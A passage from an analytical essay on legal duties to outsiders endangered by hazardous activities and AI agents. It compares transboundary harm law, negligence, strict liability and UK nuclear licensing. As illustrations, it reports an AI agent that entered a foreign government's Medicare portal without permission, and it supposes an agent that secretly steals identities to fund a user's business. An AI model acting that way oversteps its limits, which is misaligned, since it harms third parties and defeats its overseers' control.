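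The United States government took up the farmers' case, and in 1935 the two countries agreed to send it to arbitration. Canada paid $350,000 for damage through 1931, and in 1938 the tribunal awarded another $78,000 for damage since then. In its final decision in 1941, the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct even though the government did not own the smelter.

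The tribunal also ruled that the smelter "shall be required to refrain from causing any damage through fumes" in Washington, and set limits on its emissions that varied with the season and the weather.

The case shows that a state's duty to foreigners can change how a private company runs its plant. But the farmers waited more than ten years, and they depended on a powerful government to press their claim and on Canada's agreement to arbitrate. The requirement of clear evidence was also easier to meet because the smoke had already damaged crops. The villagers would find it harder to meet for a reactor that has never had an accident, so they need a duty that applies before anything goes wrong.

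### Assess, notify and consult

The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, set out a duty of states to prevent harm across borders. Its articles apply to lawful activities that risk causing significant harm in another country through their physical consequences. Harm is significant if it is more than detectable, even if it is not serious. The articles cover both a small chance of disaster and a large chance of lesser harm.

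The state where the activity takes place must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm, or at least to minimise the risk. This is a duty of due diligence, which requires the state to make its best efforts but not to guarantee that no harm will occur. The Commission says the care must be in proportion to the danger and what one would expect of a good government, so a rich country with experienced regulators has to do more than a poor one. States must also look for dangerous activities they do not yet know about, and keep up with changes in technology.

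A government can't excuse itself by saying its laws were too weak. The Commission recalls the *Alabama* arbitration, in which the United States complained that Britain had let shipyards build warships for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain argued that due diligence meant "such care as Governments ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns". The tribunal objected that this ignored a government's duty to amend its laws when they are insufficient.

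The articles turn due diligence into a procedure:

1. The state must require anyone who wants to carry out the activity to get its permission first, and must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad.
2. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state must notify the countries likely to be affected, send them the technical information behind the assessment, and wait up to six months for a reply before deciding.
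3. If any of the countries asks for consultations, they must all look in good faith for measures they can accept.

The consultations must be more than a formality, but the other countries have no veto. If the consultations fail, the first state may still allow the activity, but it must take the other countries' interests into account. The Commission wanted to protect the neighbours without letting them block projects that a country needs for its economic development.

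These procedures resemble Benvenisti's duties to consider and hear foreigners. Governments consult each other, but the articles also require the states concerned to give the public at risk relevant information and find out its views. The articles go further than Benvenisti's minimum in that a state may have to make its companies spend heavily on prevention.

The International Law Commission's articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them, according to Sreenivasa Rao Pemmaraju, the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023). The Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* reports that they had led to no treaty by July 2015. They bind states only so far as they reflect customary law, the rules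 that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it.

### The climate opinion of 2025

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave a unanimous advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. It held that the duty to prevent significant harm across borders is part of customary law and covers greenhouse gas emissions. *A landmark climate verdict*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, notes that states owe this duty to the international community as a whole, not just to the neighbour that suffers the harm. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) reports that the Court rejected an argument by some high-emitting countries that the climate treaties took precedence in defining their obligations.

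The Court treated the duty as one of due diligence and called the standard stringent because the threat is so serious. Each state's obligations depend on the science, agreed international standards and what that state is able to do. A state can breach the duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions. Those harmed by climate change may be entitled to reparations, according to *ICJ* (Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere, 2025), though they would have to show that a state's breach caused their loss. An advisory opinion carries weight as the Court's view of existing law, though it does not itself bind states.

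The opinion also contains the phrase "trustees of humanity". Benvenisti discusses this in a new essay, *Trustees of Humanity: From Juridical Metaphor to Legal Concept*, which International Law Reporter's *Benvenisti* (2026) summarises. He argues that the opinion supports his theory because it denies that a state's responsibilities are purely domestic and requires states to consider others. He also thinks the theory can answer when states' obligations about emissions first arose, a question the Court left open.

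The Court's reference to trustees gives Benvenisti's argument only limited support. It appeared in a discussion of fairness between generations, the idea that people alive today should pass on decent living conditions to those who come after them. Benvenisti's original article was about what a state owes to foreigners, most of whom are alive now. The duty to prevent harm across borders supports his argument better, but the Court could have derived that duty from Trail Smelter and later cases without the idea of trusteeship.

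### The reactor and the village

A nuclear plant close to a border is the kind of activity the Commission had in mind. A meltdown is unlikely but would be disastrous, and fallout is a physical consequence. Before licensing the plant, the government would have to make sure someone had assessed the danger to the village as well as to its own towns. The operator could write the assessment, but the government would be responsible for its conclusions. The government could not exempt a plant that was already running, because the articles require states to review existing licences too.

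The operator's government would then send the assessment to the villagers' government, which could ask for a second cooling system and might offer to pay part of the cost. The Commission thinks such an offer can make it reasonable to expect more expensive precautions, but the operator or its own state must still pay for the essential ones. The operator's government might point out that reactors in the villagers' country have only one cooling system. This would weaken the case for a second one but would not be decisive.

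If the talks failed, the plant could run with one cooling system, provided its government had still used due diligence. The villagers would still be better off than before, because their government would have the technical information and could prepare for an accident. The two governments would also have to tell the villagers about the risk and ask for their views. The Espoo Convention of 1991, which covers nuclear power stations, goes further for countries that have joined it. The state licensing a plant must give people across the border an opportunity to comment equivalent to the one its own public has.

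Where no such treaty applies, the villagers depend heavily on their own government. In Hohfeld's terms, their state holds the claim to formal notice and consultations, and it might not press that claim if it buys electricity from the plant or wants its neighbour's help with something else.

### An AI system that acts abroad

The articles fit AI less well, mainly because they cover only physical consequences. The Commission added this limit to exclude harm from monetary and economic policy, and said the harm must follow from the physical nature of the activity. An AI agent that shut down a hospital's power supply could kill patients, but it is debatable whether their deaths would follow from the physical nature of running software. The Medicare breach, which had only a minor impact, probably falls outside the articles.

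An older rule has no such limit. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, which arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. This rule is hard to apply to AI agents because it covers only what a state knowingly allows, and even OpenAI did not know for weeks what its agent had done in Australia.

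If governments extended the articles to AI, it would be possible to assess the risk. The Commission's test is demanding because it depends on what a properly informed observer would have known, so a developer could not defend itself by saying that it had underestimated its own system. Such an observer would consider not only the research question about medical spending, which may look harmless, but also that the agent had internet access and lacked the usual safeguards.

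The other two steps would need more changes. A reactor's neighbours are known in advance, but an agent may contact a computer in any country, and nobody can wait six months before each of billions of runs. Governments would have to notify and consult one another, probably through an international organisation, about a type of system before its developer connected it to the internet. They could agree, for example, on what agents must do when a website refuses them access and how quickly a developer must report an intrusion.

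The articles already require a state that cannot identify every country at risk beforehand to notify the others once it learns which they are. If this had applied to the Medicare breach, the American government would have had to warn Australia soon after hearing of it. But it could have done so only if OpenAI had told it about the breach.

### From states to companies

This dependence on what companies tell their governments is part of a wider gap in the articles, which place no duties on companies. Where a private company runs the dangerous activity, the Commission says, the state only has to set up suitable regulation and apply it. The villagers therefore depend on the company's government to regulate it well, and on their own government to complain if that doesn't happen.

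If a government is lenient with a company it depends on, other countries have grounds to complain that it failed to exercise due diligence. After a chemical accident at the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland accepted that it had failed to regulate its pharmaceutical industry with due diligence. Such an admission may lead to better rules, but only after an accident has happened.

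A careful government can also fail to prevent harm. Suppose the plant's regulator sets strict rules and inspects every month, but the operator hides a cracked pipe and the reactor melts down. The regulator may have done everything that due diligence requires, and if so, its state has broken no duty under the articles. The operator has broken its country's law, but it has no duty to the villagers under the articles. Whether the villagers can sue depends on that country's law and on any treaty about nuclear accidents.

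Some of Benvenisti's reasoning could apply directly to companies. He lists multinational corporations and foreign states among the powers that leave individuals with little say over their lives. His argument from equal moral worth applies to companies more easily than his argument from the ownership of the earth, because companies do not claim territory as states do. A government can justify some preference for its citizens on the grounds that it exists to serve them and that other governments do the same for theirs. A company can say that it exists to serve its shareholders, but this is a poor reason to expose strangers to danger, since no other company exists to protect those strangers.

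A developer that accepted this argument could assess the risks its agents pose abroad, warn the people affected and listen to their complaints without waiting for a treaty. OpenAI, for example, could have called the Australian government in August without asking the US government for permission.

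## How much care is owed

A controller can accept that it must take care not to injure strangers and still not know how much care is enough. No precaution makes a reactor perfectly safe, and an operator that bought every available precaution would go out of business. Courts have several standards for deciding how much care is required, and one standard can require a precaution that another does not.

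Suppose the reactor near the border has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $50 billion of harm to people outside the plant. (Real reactors should be far safer than this invented one.) The expected harm, the harm multiplied by its probability, is $50 million a year. A second cooling system that halved the probability would prevent an average of $25 million of harm a year. The operator's duty to buy it may depend on whether it costs $20 million a year or $40 million.

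### Reasonable care

On 26 August 1928 May Donoghue drank some ginger beer that a friend had bought for her in a Scottish café. She said that a decomposed snail came out of the bottle and that she fell ill. Her friend had paid, so she had no contract with the café, and she had none with the manufacturer either. In *M'Alister or Donoghue (Pauper) v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords decided that she would have a claim against the manufacturer if her story was true. The vote was three to two, according to Skrine's *Love Thy Neighbour*.

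Lord Atkin said that people must take reasonable care to avoid doing things they can foresee would be likely to injure their neighbours. In law, a neighbour is anyone so closely affected by what you do that you ought to have them in mind when you do it.

This duty of care suits affected third parties because it arises from the danger and needs no agreement. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that an AI company owes it to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty is also directed, meaning that it is owed to particular people. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), New York's highest court rejected the claim of a woman hurt on a station platform because the railway's guards had been careless only towards another passenger's parcel. The villagers could easily show that carelessness with a reactor endangers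 people like them.

Reasonable care means the care that a reasonably careful person would take in the same situation, and the law does not define it with a number. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a ball from a cricket ground had struck a woman in the road outside. Balls had left the ground only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords found that the club had not been careless. Lord Reid added that if people cannot play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there at all, a remark quoted by the legal scholar Ramakrishnan in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On that approach, the price of the cooling system would not matter once the danger was substantial. Most courts do consider the price, and one American judge suggested how to do so.

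### The Hand formula

In January 1944 a barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man who was supposed to look after it was ashore. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for losing it. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that this depended on the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the size *L* of the resulting loss, and the burden *B* of taking precautions. A party that leaves out a precaution is careless, in the version that Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* gives, if

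*B* < *P* × *L*.

For a precaution that makes an accident less likely without ruling it out, *P* is the reduction in the accident's probability. The second cooling system reduces that probability by 1 in 2,000, and 1/2,000 of $50 billion is $25 million, so the Hand formula requires the system if it costs $20 million a year but not if it costs $40 million.

The formula makes sense when the same party would pay for the precaution and suffer the loss, and Hand was judging a company's care for its own barge. Under the formula, the operator of the border plant must treat the villagers' losses as if they were its own, which is more than many companies do. But if the system costs $40 million, an operator that goes without it has not been careless and would owe the villagers nothing after a meltdown.

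### Reasonably practicable precautions

British safety law requires more. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal considered the case of a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. A statute required mine owners to make such roads secure unless this was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that propping up every road in its mines would cost too much, but it lost the case. Lord Justice Asquith explained that, before any accident happens, a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may omit the precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

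The judges did not say how far costs must exceed benefits to be grossly disproportionate. Guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive repeats figures from the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. They suggest that costs could reach three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public. If the limit is three times, the operator has to pay up to $75 million a year to prevent $25 million of harm, so it must buy the cooling system at either price.

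This standard also puts the burden of proof on the mine owner or operator. Under ordinary negligence law, a villager has to prove that the operator was careless, though most of the evidence is inside the plant.

An operator that is not required to spend $40 million to prevent $25 million of harm would probably pay the money to its shareholders. An economist might call the spending wasteful because the same money could prevent more harm on the roads, but that would be a good objection only if the operator were going to spend it there. The company that estimates the danger also usually saves money if the estimate is low, which is a practical reason to require more than the Hand formula does. A threefold margin protects people against some of that optimism.

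### Liability without fault

If a neighbour's pet tiger bites your hand off, the neighbour has to compensate you, however carefully he kept it. Weil uses this example in *Your AI Breaks It?* to explain strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which also covers blasting with dynamite. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, American courts decide whether an activity belongs in this class by considering how great the danger is, how far care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is and how common it is. The courts rarely add new activities to the class.

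Strict liability makes the operator pay for the harm but lets it choose which precautions to take. An operator that could pay for any accident would save an average of $25 million a year in damages by installing the second system. It would buy the system at $20 million but not at $40 million, as the Hand formula requires. The villagers would still be better off than under the Hand formula, because they would receive compensation after a meltdown whether or not the operator had bought the system.

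The choice of rule can also affect whether the plant runs at all. Suppose it earns $30 million a year before safety costs and the cooling system costs $20 million. Under negligence law, an operator that has bought the system owes no damages, so it keeps $10 million and stays open. But even with the system, the plant does an average of $25 million of harm a year. Under strict liability, the operator would have to pay for that harm and would do better to close.

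Nuclear law provides the clearest example of strict liability. Under the Paris and Vienna conventions, and under similar national laws, the operator is liable for a nuclear accident whether or not anyone was careless, and it must carry insurance. The villagers could claim if both countries had joined the same convention, though normally only in the courts of the country where the accident happened. They would have to show that the accident caused their losses, but not how it happened or who was at fault.

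In return, many countries limit what the operator has to pay. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability. About $16 billion is available, from insurance and from contributions by all the country's reactor operators. The hypothetical accident would leave $34 billion of harm uncovered. Weil thinks such a cap makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims rather than to prevent catastrophes.

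Even without a cap on liability, an operator may be unable to pay for the damage it causes. Japan sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but the Tokyo Electric Power Company could not have paid for the Fukushima accident of 2011 on its own. The Japanese state provided funds and took control of the company the following year.

### Defendants who cannot pay

The American economist and lawyer Steven Shavell analysed this difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A defendant is judgment-proof to the extent that it cannot pay the damages a court could order. Such a defendant has too little reason to be careful, because it can lose no more than its own wealth, however much harm it causes.

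Suppose the border plant's operator is worth $10 billion and fears only damages. Like Olson's bandit, it would bear only part of the harm from a meltdown, $10 billion out of $50 billion. Under strict liability, the second cooling system would save it 1/2,000 of $10 billion a year, or $5 million, so it would not buy the system at either price. If the possible harm grew to $500 billion while the operator's customers and wealth stayed the same, the system would still save it only $5 million a year.

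Negligence law works slightly better here. If a court would accept the second system as reasonable care, buying it frees the operator from liability. The operator then saves 1/1,000 of $10 billion, or $10 million a year. It would therefore buy a system that cost $8 million, which it would refuse under strict liability. It would still not pay $20 million.

Ramakrishnan gives this as a reason to prefer negligence law for AI catastrophes. He imagines a developer worth $5 billion that could cause $200 billion of harm. Spending $10 million on safety measures would leave a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, spending $50 million would leave 0.5 per cent, and spending $200 million would leave 0.1 per cent. He says negligence law would give the developer a significant incentive to choose one of the two more expensive options.

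That is true, but the incentive may be too weak. By the Hand formula, the developer should choose the $200 million programme, since the last $150 million prevents $800 million of expected harm. But if it stops at the $10 million programme, it has a 1 per cent chance of losing its $5 billion, an expected loss of $50 million. Its total expected cost would then be $60 million, far less than $200 million. If damages were its only concern, it would spend at most $50 million, and only if it expected a jury to accept that as enough.

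Shavell also observed, in earlier work, that people who cause harm may never be sued. If the villagers had only an even chance of winning in a foreign court, the $5 million saving would shrink to $2.5 million. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers charged safer operators less. An operator that had to insure the whole $50 billion would buy the $20 million system if doing so cut its premium by $25 million. But few insurers would offer that much cover, especially for a technology with no accident record on which to base a price.

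Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* doubts that managers make such calculations at all. It suggests that they tend to put extreme risks out of their minds because the costs are so large. If so, even $5 million may overstate the pressure on the operator.

None of this reduces what the operator owes the villagers. Its duty under the Hand formula depends on the harm it might do, not on how much of that harm it could pay for. Otherwise a company could reduce its duty by moving its assets to another firm.

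### Whose costs and whose benefits

The Hand formula adds up everyone's losses, regardless of who bears them. This can leave poor people with less protection, because their houses and earnings are worth less in money. If the same accident counted as only $30 billion of harm because the people downwind were poor, the second system would prevent an average of $15 million of harm a year, and the formula would no longer require it at a cost of $20 million.

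Even a fairer valuation would not show whether the people who bear the risk get any of the benefit. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks this matters more than the total. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by others, though other considerations can override it. Applied without exceptions, this right would forbid driving, since every driver endangers pedestrians a little. Hansson would therefore allow people to impose risks as part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits each person exposed to the risks. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but each gains from being allowed to drive.

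The villagers have no such exchange with the operator. They bear a risk but receive no electricity and impose no comparable risk on anyone across the border. On Hansson's view, the operator can't justify the danger to them by how much its customers save. Even the second cooling system would not be enough, because the villagers would still face a 1-in-2,000 yearly chance of disaster without any benefit. The operator might also have to sell them cheap power, or its country might have to accept a similar risk from a chemical works on the villagers' side of the border.

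This account explains well what is unfair about the villagers' position, but it is less helpful in deciding how much to spend on cooling. What it requires also depends heavily on what counts as a system. The operator could say that the villagers benefit from modern industry as a whole, which would justify almost any plant. But if each plant had to benefit everyone it endangered, a single household could block a very valuable one.

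AI developers often rely on the broad version of this argument when they say that everyone will benefit from their work. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was researching medical spending, and better research might one day help the people Medicare insures. But those people had no assurance of receiving anything, and a hope of future benefits is not yet an exchange.

### Prospects and victims

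The contractualism of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a different reason not to add up costs and benefits. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject the principles that would allow it. Under this theory, people can object only on their own behalf, so many small objections do not combine to outweigh a serious one.

Suppose that ten million customers would share the $40 million cost of the cooling system, paying $4 a year each. Suppose also that a meltdown would kill 1,000 of the million people within reach of the fallout. Contractualists would compare the objection of one customer with the objection of one person living near the plant, rather than $40 million with $25 million. They disagree about how to measure the second person's objection.

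On the *ex ante* view, which the philosopher Johann Frick defends in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), what matters is each person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen. The second system would halve a villager's one-in-a-million annual chance of dying in a meltdown. This benefit is small, but so is the $4 cost, so she may well have the stronger objection. If the system cost each customer $100 a year, she probably would not, since people commonly accept larger risks to save less money.

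On the *ex post* view, the care owed depends on the harm that victims will actually suffer. If the reactor melts down, 1,000 people will die, and none of them would think $100 a year from each customer too much to pay to prevent it. On this view, the operator must buy the system at almost any price if it can divide the cost among enough customers. Critics reply that the same reasoning would forbid air travel, because crashing aircraft occasionally hit people who never fly. Scanlon first held a similar view but later abandoned it.

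The *ex ante* view has its own difficulty, because it seems to permit deaths as long as nobody knows whose they will be. It might even allow doctors to choose one person by lottery for a fatal experiment, if the results would improve everyone's chances of survival. Frick answers that each step must be justifiable when someone takes it, and the doctors could not justify the last step, performing the experiment, to the person they had chosen. Running a reactor involves no later step of that kind, since who is exposed depends on the weather.

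The two views also differ on small leaks. A leak that killed an average of one person a year among the million would give each of them the same chance of dying as the meltdown does, so on the *ex ante* view the two dangers are equally serious. But someone will almost certainly die of the leak within ten years, while the reactor will probably run for its whole life without melting down. A contractualist who looks only for actual victims may therefore worry more about the leak.

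The *ex ante* view seems more practical, because almost every large activity eventually kills someone. The choice between the two views matters less for the worst AI risks. If a system had a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone, each person's own chance of dying from it would also be 1 in 1,000. On either view, each person would have a serious objection to that risk, and a small saving for each customer would not outweigh it.

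### Negligence and AI

The Hand formula requires a probability of harm, which nobody knows for AI systems. Suppose an AI developer could halve the yearly chance that its agents do $50 billion of harm. If the present chance is 1 in 100, halving it is worth $250 million a year, and the developer should pay $40 million to do so. If it is 1 in 10,000, halving it is worth $2.5 million a year, and even a standard that requires precautions costing up to three times their benefit would not require a $20 million one. Expert estimates differ by at least this factor of 100, so the dispute over the probability can matter more than the choice of standard.

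Ramakrishnan still thinks that ordinary negligence law is the best foundation for AI liability, mainly because it covers many ways of causing harm. Its duty of care applies to a company's internal systems, including an agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal. The special rules for defective products would not cover such an agent, because they apply only to products that a company sells or distributes.

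But negligence law mostly protects people against physical injury and damage to property. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters someone's database without damaging it, forcing the owner to spend a lot of money investigating the threat. A person who did this might break American computer crime law, yet the owner could recover nothing in tort from a careless developer. This is close to what happened to Services Australia. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts extend the duty of care, so that developers must take reasonable care to stop their agents from doing what would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it.

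His other proposal is that a jury could infer the developer was careless, without further evidence, if a model does something plainly unacceptable, such as encouraging a user to kill himself. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful, as the Coal Board had to prove its defence. This would help outsiders considerably. They may not find an expert willing to testify for them, because many independent specialists once worked for the leading developers or depend on them for access to their models.

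These changes would help Services Australia more than the people insured by Medicare, since nobody has shown that those people suffered a loss. They would also leave the problem of insolvency unsolved. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment may take greater risks, because it has little left to lose and only a very large profit can save it.

Ramakrishnan also worries that liability could discourage companies from looking for problems. When a company investigates a danger, the investigation can be used as evidence that it knew about the danger. This can lead to punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation when a company's conduct was especially bad. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, which a company more afraid of lawsuits might have decided not to do.

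### Strict liability for AI

Weil would make developers of the most advanced AI pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. He argues that courts ask narrow questions about carelessness. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger or the car needed to be so heavy. He expects them to ask whether an AI company ran the usual tests, not whether it should have released a system that nobody fully understands.

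*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design for cases in which nobody would otherwise be liable. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities to raise money. If neither the user nor any company that had modified the model could have foreseen this, the original developer would have to pay.

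Ramakrishnan replies that courts can already find that releasing something was itself careless. A court in Pennsylvania, for example, has held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour. He is probably right about what the law permits, but it is not yet clear whether judges and juries will often condemn the decision to release a model when the developer followed its industry's usual practice.

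His stronger objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they do, although they cannot charge for all the good. Suppose a medical model earns its developer $30 million a year, does another $60 million of good to people who pay nothing for it, and causes an average of $50 million of harm. The public gains overall, but under strict liability the developer would withdraw the model. Weil responds that governments could subsidise useful AI. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could aim subsidies precisely enough, because a developer would still have reason to disable each feature that might lead to a lawsuit. This seems a good reason not to apply strict liability to every mistake a chatbot makes, but it is a weaker reason to exempt a developer whose agents could do $50 billion of harm to strangers.

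### Charging for near misses

Weil recognises that strict liability alone would not give a developer worth $10 billion enough reason to prevent $50 billion of harm, so he proposes punitive damages after smaller accidents. If an AI system does limited harm in a way that shows it could have caused a catastrophe, the developer would pay for that harm and also for the part of the larger risk that no insurer or company could cover.

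In the invented case, a catastrophe would do $40 billion more harm than the developer could pay for. Suppose there is a near miss every ten years, and 100 near misses for every catastrophe. To make up the $40 billion, the developer would have to pay an extra $400 million in punitive damages for each near miss, which it could afford. If a precaution halved both the number of near misses and the chance of catastrophe, it would save the developer an average of $20 million a year in punitive damages and $5 million a year in ordinary damages. That $25 million is more than the precaution's cost of $20 million a year, so the developer would once again buy it.

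As Weil acknowledges, this depends on having enough near misses. If there were only two for every catastrophe, a court would have to award $20 billion in damages for each, twice what the developer has. The precaution also has to prevent both near misses and catastrophes. If a system behaved well until it could cause a disaster, there would be no earlier near misses for which a court could award damages.

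Courts would have to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened, and they might not be allowed to award the full amount. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. If a near miss did $10 million of harm, an extra $400 million would be forty times the compensation. Victims abroad would face another obstacle, since a judgment may be hard to enforce where the developer has few assets, as Weil accepts.

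Hyperdimensional favors leaving most ordinary AI risks to contracts between developers and their business customers, which could include some compensation for third parties. In return, developers would be protected from lawsuits. A reader objected that the main dispute is about a careless developer and an injured outsider who have no contract with each other. The reader was right, because under this scheme the outsider would give up a claim in exchange for terms that other people had negotiated.

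Charging for near misses at least leaves outsiders with a claim, but it gives developers a strong reason to hide their near misses. If each one cost $400 million, a developer that found one in its own records would be tempted to say nothing. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to look for the harm they cause or to disclose it. That would help if the victims eventually discovered what had happened, but OpenAI admits that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without its email.

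## Regulatory duties and how they are checked

People endangered by a technology can usually sue only after they are hurt, and they have to find out who caused the injury. A statute can make it an offence to expose people to danger, so that an inspector can act before anyone is hurt. In Britain the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* does this for people outside a firm as well as for its workers. Section 3 requires every employer to run its business so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, people it does not employ "are not thereby exposed to risks to their health or safety".

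### People outside the firm

The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces much of the Act, sets out three conditions for the duty in *Scope and application of section 3 HSWA*. There must be an employer or self-employed person, a risk to the health or safety of someone who does not work for them, and a link between that risk and the way they run the business. Nobody has to have been injured. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of London's Science Museum over legionella bacteria in its cooling towers, although the prosecution had not shown that any passer-by breathed them in.

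If the border plant were in Britain, this section would seem to protect the villagers. They would not need a contract with the operator, and nothing in the wording excludes people who live abroad. But they could not enforce the section themselves, because the Act gives nobody a right to sue over a breach. A breach is a crime, and Designing Buildings' *Health and safety at work etc act 1974* lists the maximum penalty as two years in prison and an unlimited fine. In Hohfeld's terms, the state holds the claim and the villagers only benefit from the duty, though they keep any claim they have in negligence.

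Section 3 also requires employers to tell outsiders about aspects of their work that might affect the outsiders' safety, but only in cases that regulations specify. This duty is separate from the duty to keep people safe. An operator that told the villagers frankly about its cracked pipes would still break the law if it could reasonably have repaired them.

The section covers hazards ranging from loose roof tiles to reactors. HSE calls its scope very broad and has a policy to guide officials on when to enforce it. The section requires a plant's operator to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, but it does not specify which equipment an inspector should check. British law therefore also requires a licence for reactors.

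### Licensing a reactor

The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 forbids anyone to operate a reactor without a licence. The regulator, now called the Office for Nuclear Regulation, must attach whatever conditions it "considers necessary or desirable in the interests of safety", according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*. The 36 standard conditions, reproduced in the regulator's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), define safety as the safety of people "whether on or off the site".

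The UK Government's latest report under the international Convention on Nuclear Safety gives licence-holders the primary responsibility for safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) says that an applicant must be a company with independent authority over the site, even if it has a parent company. It must employ enough experts to understand the reactor's design and judge its contractors' work. A director whose neglect leads to a safety offence can face prosecution. The company must also show that it will control the site until it has been cleaned up, which may mean several hundred years for a power reactor.

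The operator then has to write a safety case. For the second cooling system, the operator might claim that the reactor will stay cool if the main pumps fail. It would argue that the two systems have separate pipes and power supplies, so no single fault can disable both, and would support this with calculations and test results. The operator uses the safety case to work out limits for running the plant, such as a maximum temperature or a minimum number of working pumps. Its licence requires it to stay within them. An inspector may find it hard to judge whether a reactor is safe enough, but she can check its temperature and act on the reading before there is an accident.

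The regulator's specialists compare the application with published principles. They may also ask the applicant to practise running the site as if it had a licence, to check whether its procedures work. They consult the environmental agency and may have the applicant notify public bodies near the site, such as councils and water companies, which get three months to comment. The usual list of bodies to notify does not include a village abroad, but the regulator will consider comments from others. The chief nuclear inspector makes the decision. A rejected applicant cannot appeal, but it can ask a court to review the decision.

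When building and starting up a reactor, a licensed operator must stop at stages set by the regulator, called hold points, until the regulator consents to further work. These typically include pouring the first structural concrete, bringing in nuclear fuel and starting the first chain reaction. Once the regulator has approved one of the operator's procedures, the operator needs further approval to change it.

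After that, site inspectors check that the operator is complying with its licence. They can require additional tests and copies of records, which the operator must normally keep for 30 years. They can also order the operator to shut down any part of the plant, which it may not restart without consent. Guidance published by Folkestone & Hythe District Council describes such orders as suited to matters of major or immediate importance. The Institute for Government notes that the regulator also relies on persuasion. An operator is probably easier to persuade when it knows that the inspector can close the plant.

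### Outcomes, measures and plans

Some licence conditions set an outcome and let the operator decide how to achieve it. One requires the operator to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that radioactive material cannot leak. To enforce a rule like this, the regulator must be able to measure the outcome in time. Detectors can do this for ordinary leaks, but an operator might appear to comply by putting them where the wind seldom blows.

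An outcome rule is much less useful against rare disasters. A hypothetical reactor with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident each year has a 96 per cent chance of running for forty years without one. A second cooling system that halved that yearly chance would raise the figure to 98 per cent. An inspector could therefore learn almost nothing from forty years without an accident about whether the operator had installed the second system.

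Other conditions prescribe specific measures. For example, the operator must have a nuclear safety committee with at least seven members, and at least five people, one of them independent of the operation, must attend each meeting. Anyone can check this by counting. But the regulator has to know beforehand which measures make a plant safer, and revise its rules when the technology changes. An operator could also appoint seven well-qualified people and ignore them. To make this harder, the licence requires the operator to send the regulator a record of each meeting within 14 days, and to report any advice it intends to reject, with reasons.

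The licence also obliges the operator to write and follow plans, such as an emergency plan. The safety case works in much the same way. This approach suits a technology that the operator understands better than the regulator. The regulator does not have to know how to write the plan, but it must be able to judge whether the plan is good and find out whether the operator follows it. An operator can satisfy such a rule on paper by writing a plan so vague that it would be hard to break.

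Formal compliance can also hide dangers that people would rather not discuss. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), which compares AI with other dangerous industries, cites research finding that the way Japan governed nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima accident encouraged the "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" while companies went through the required procedures. A rehearsal is harder to fake than a document, and the British licence requires operators to rehearse their emergency plans.

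Nuclear licensing relies heavily on the operator's own plans, but the regulator can reject them and can fall back on rules of the other two types. AI laws also rely on companies' plans, usually without requiring anyone to approve them.

### The European Union's AI Act

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". This means a risk of serious, widespread harm that comes from what the most capable models can do. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The company must:

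- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
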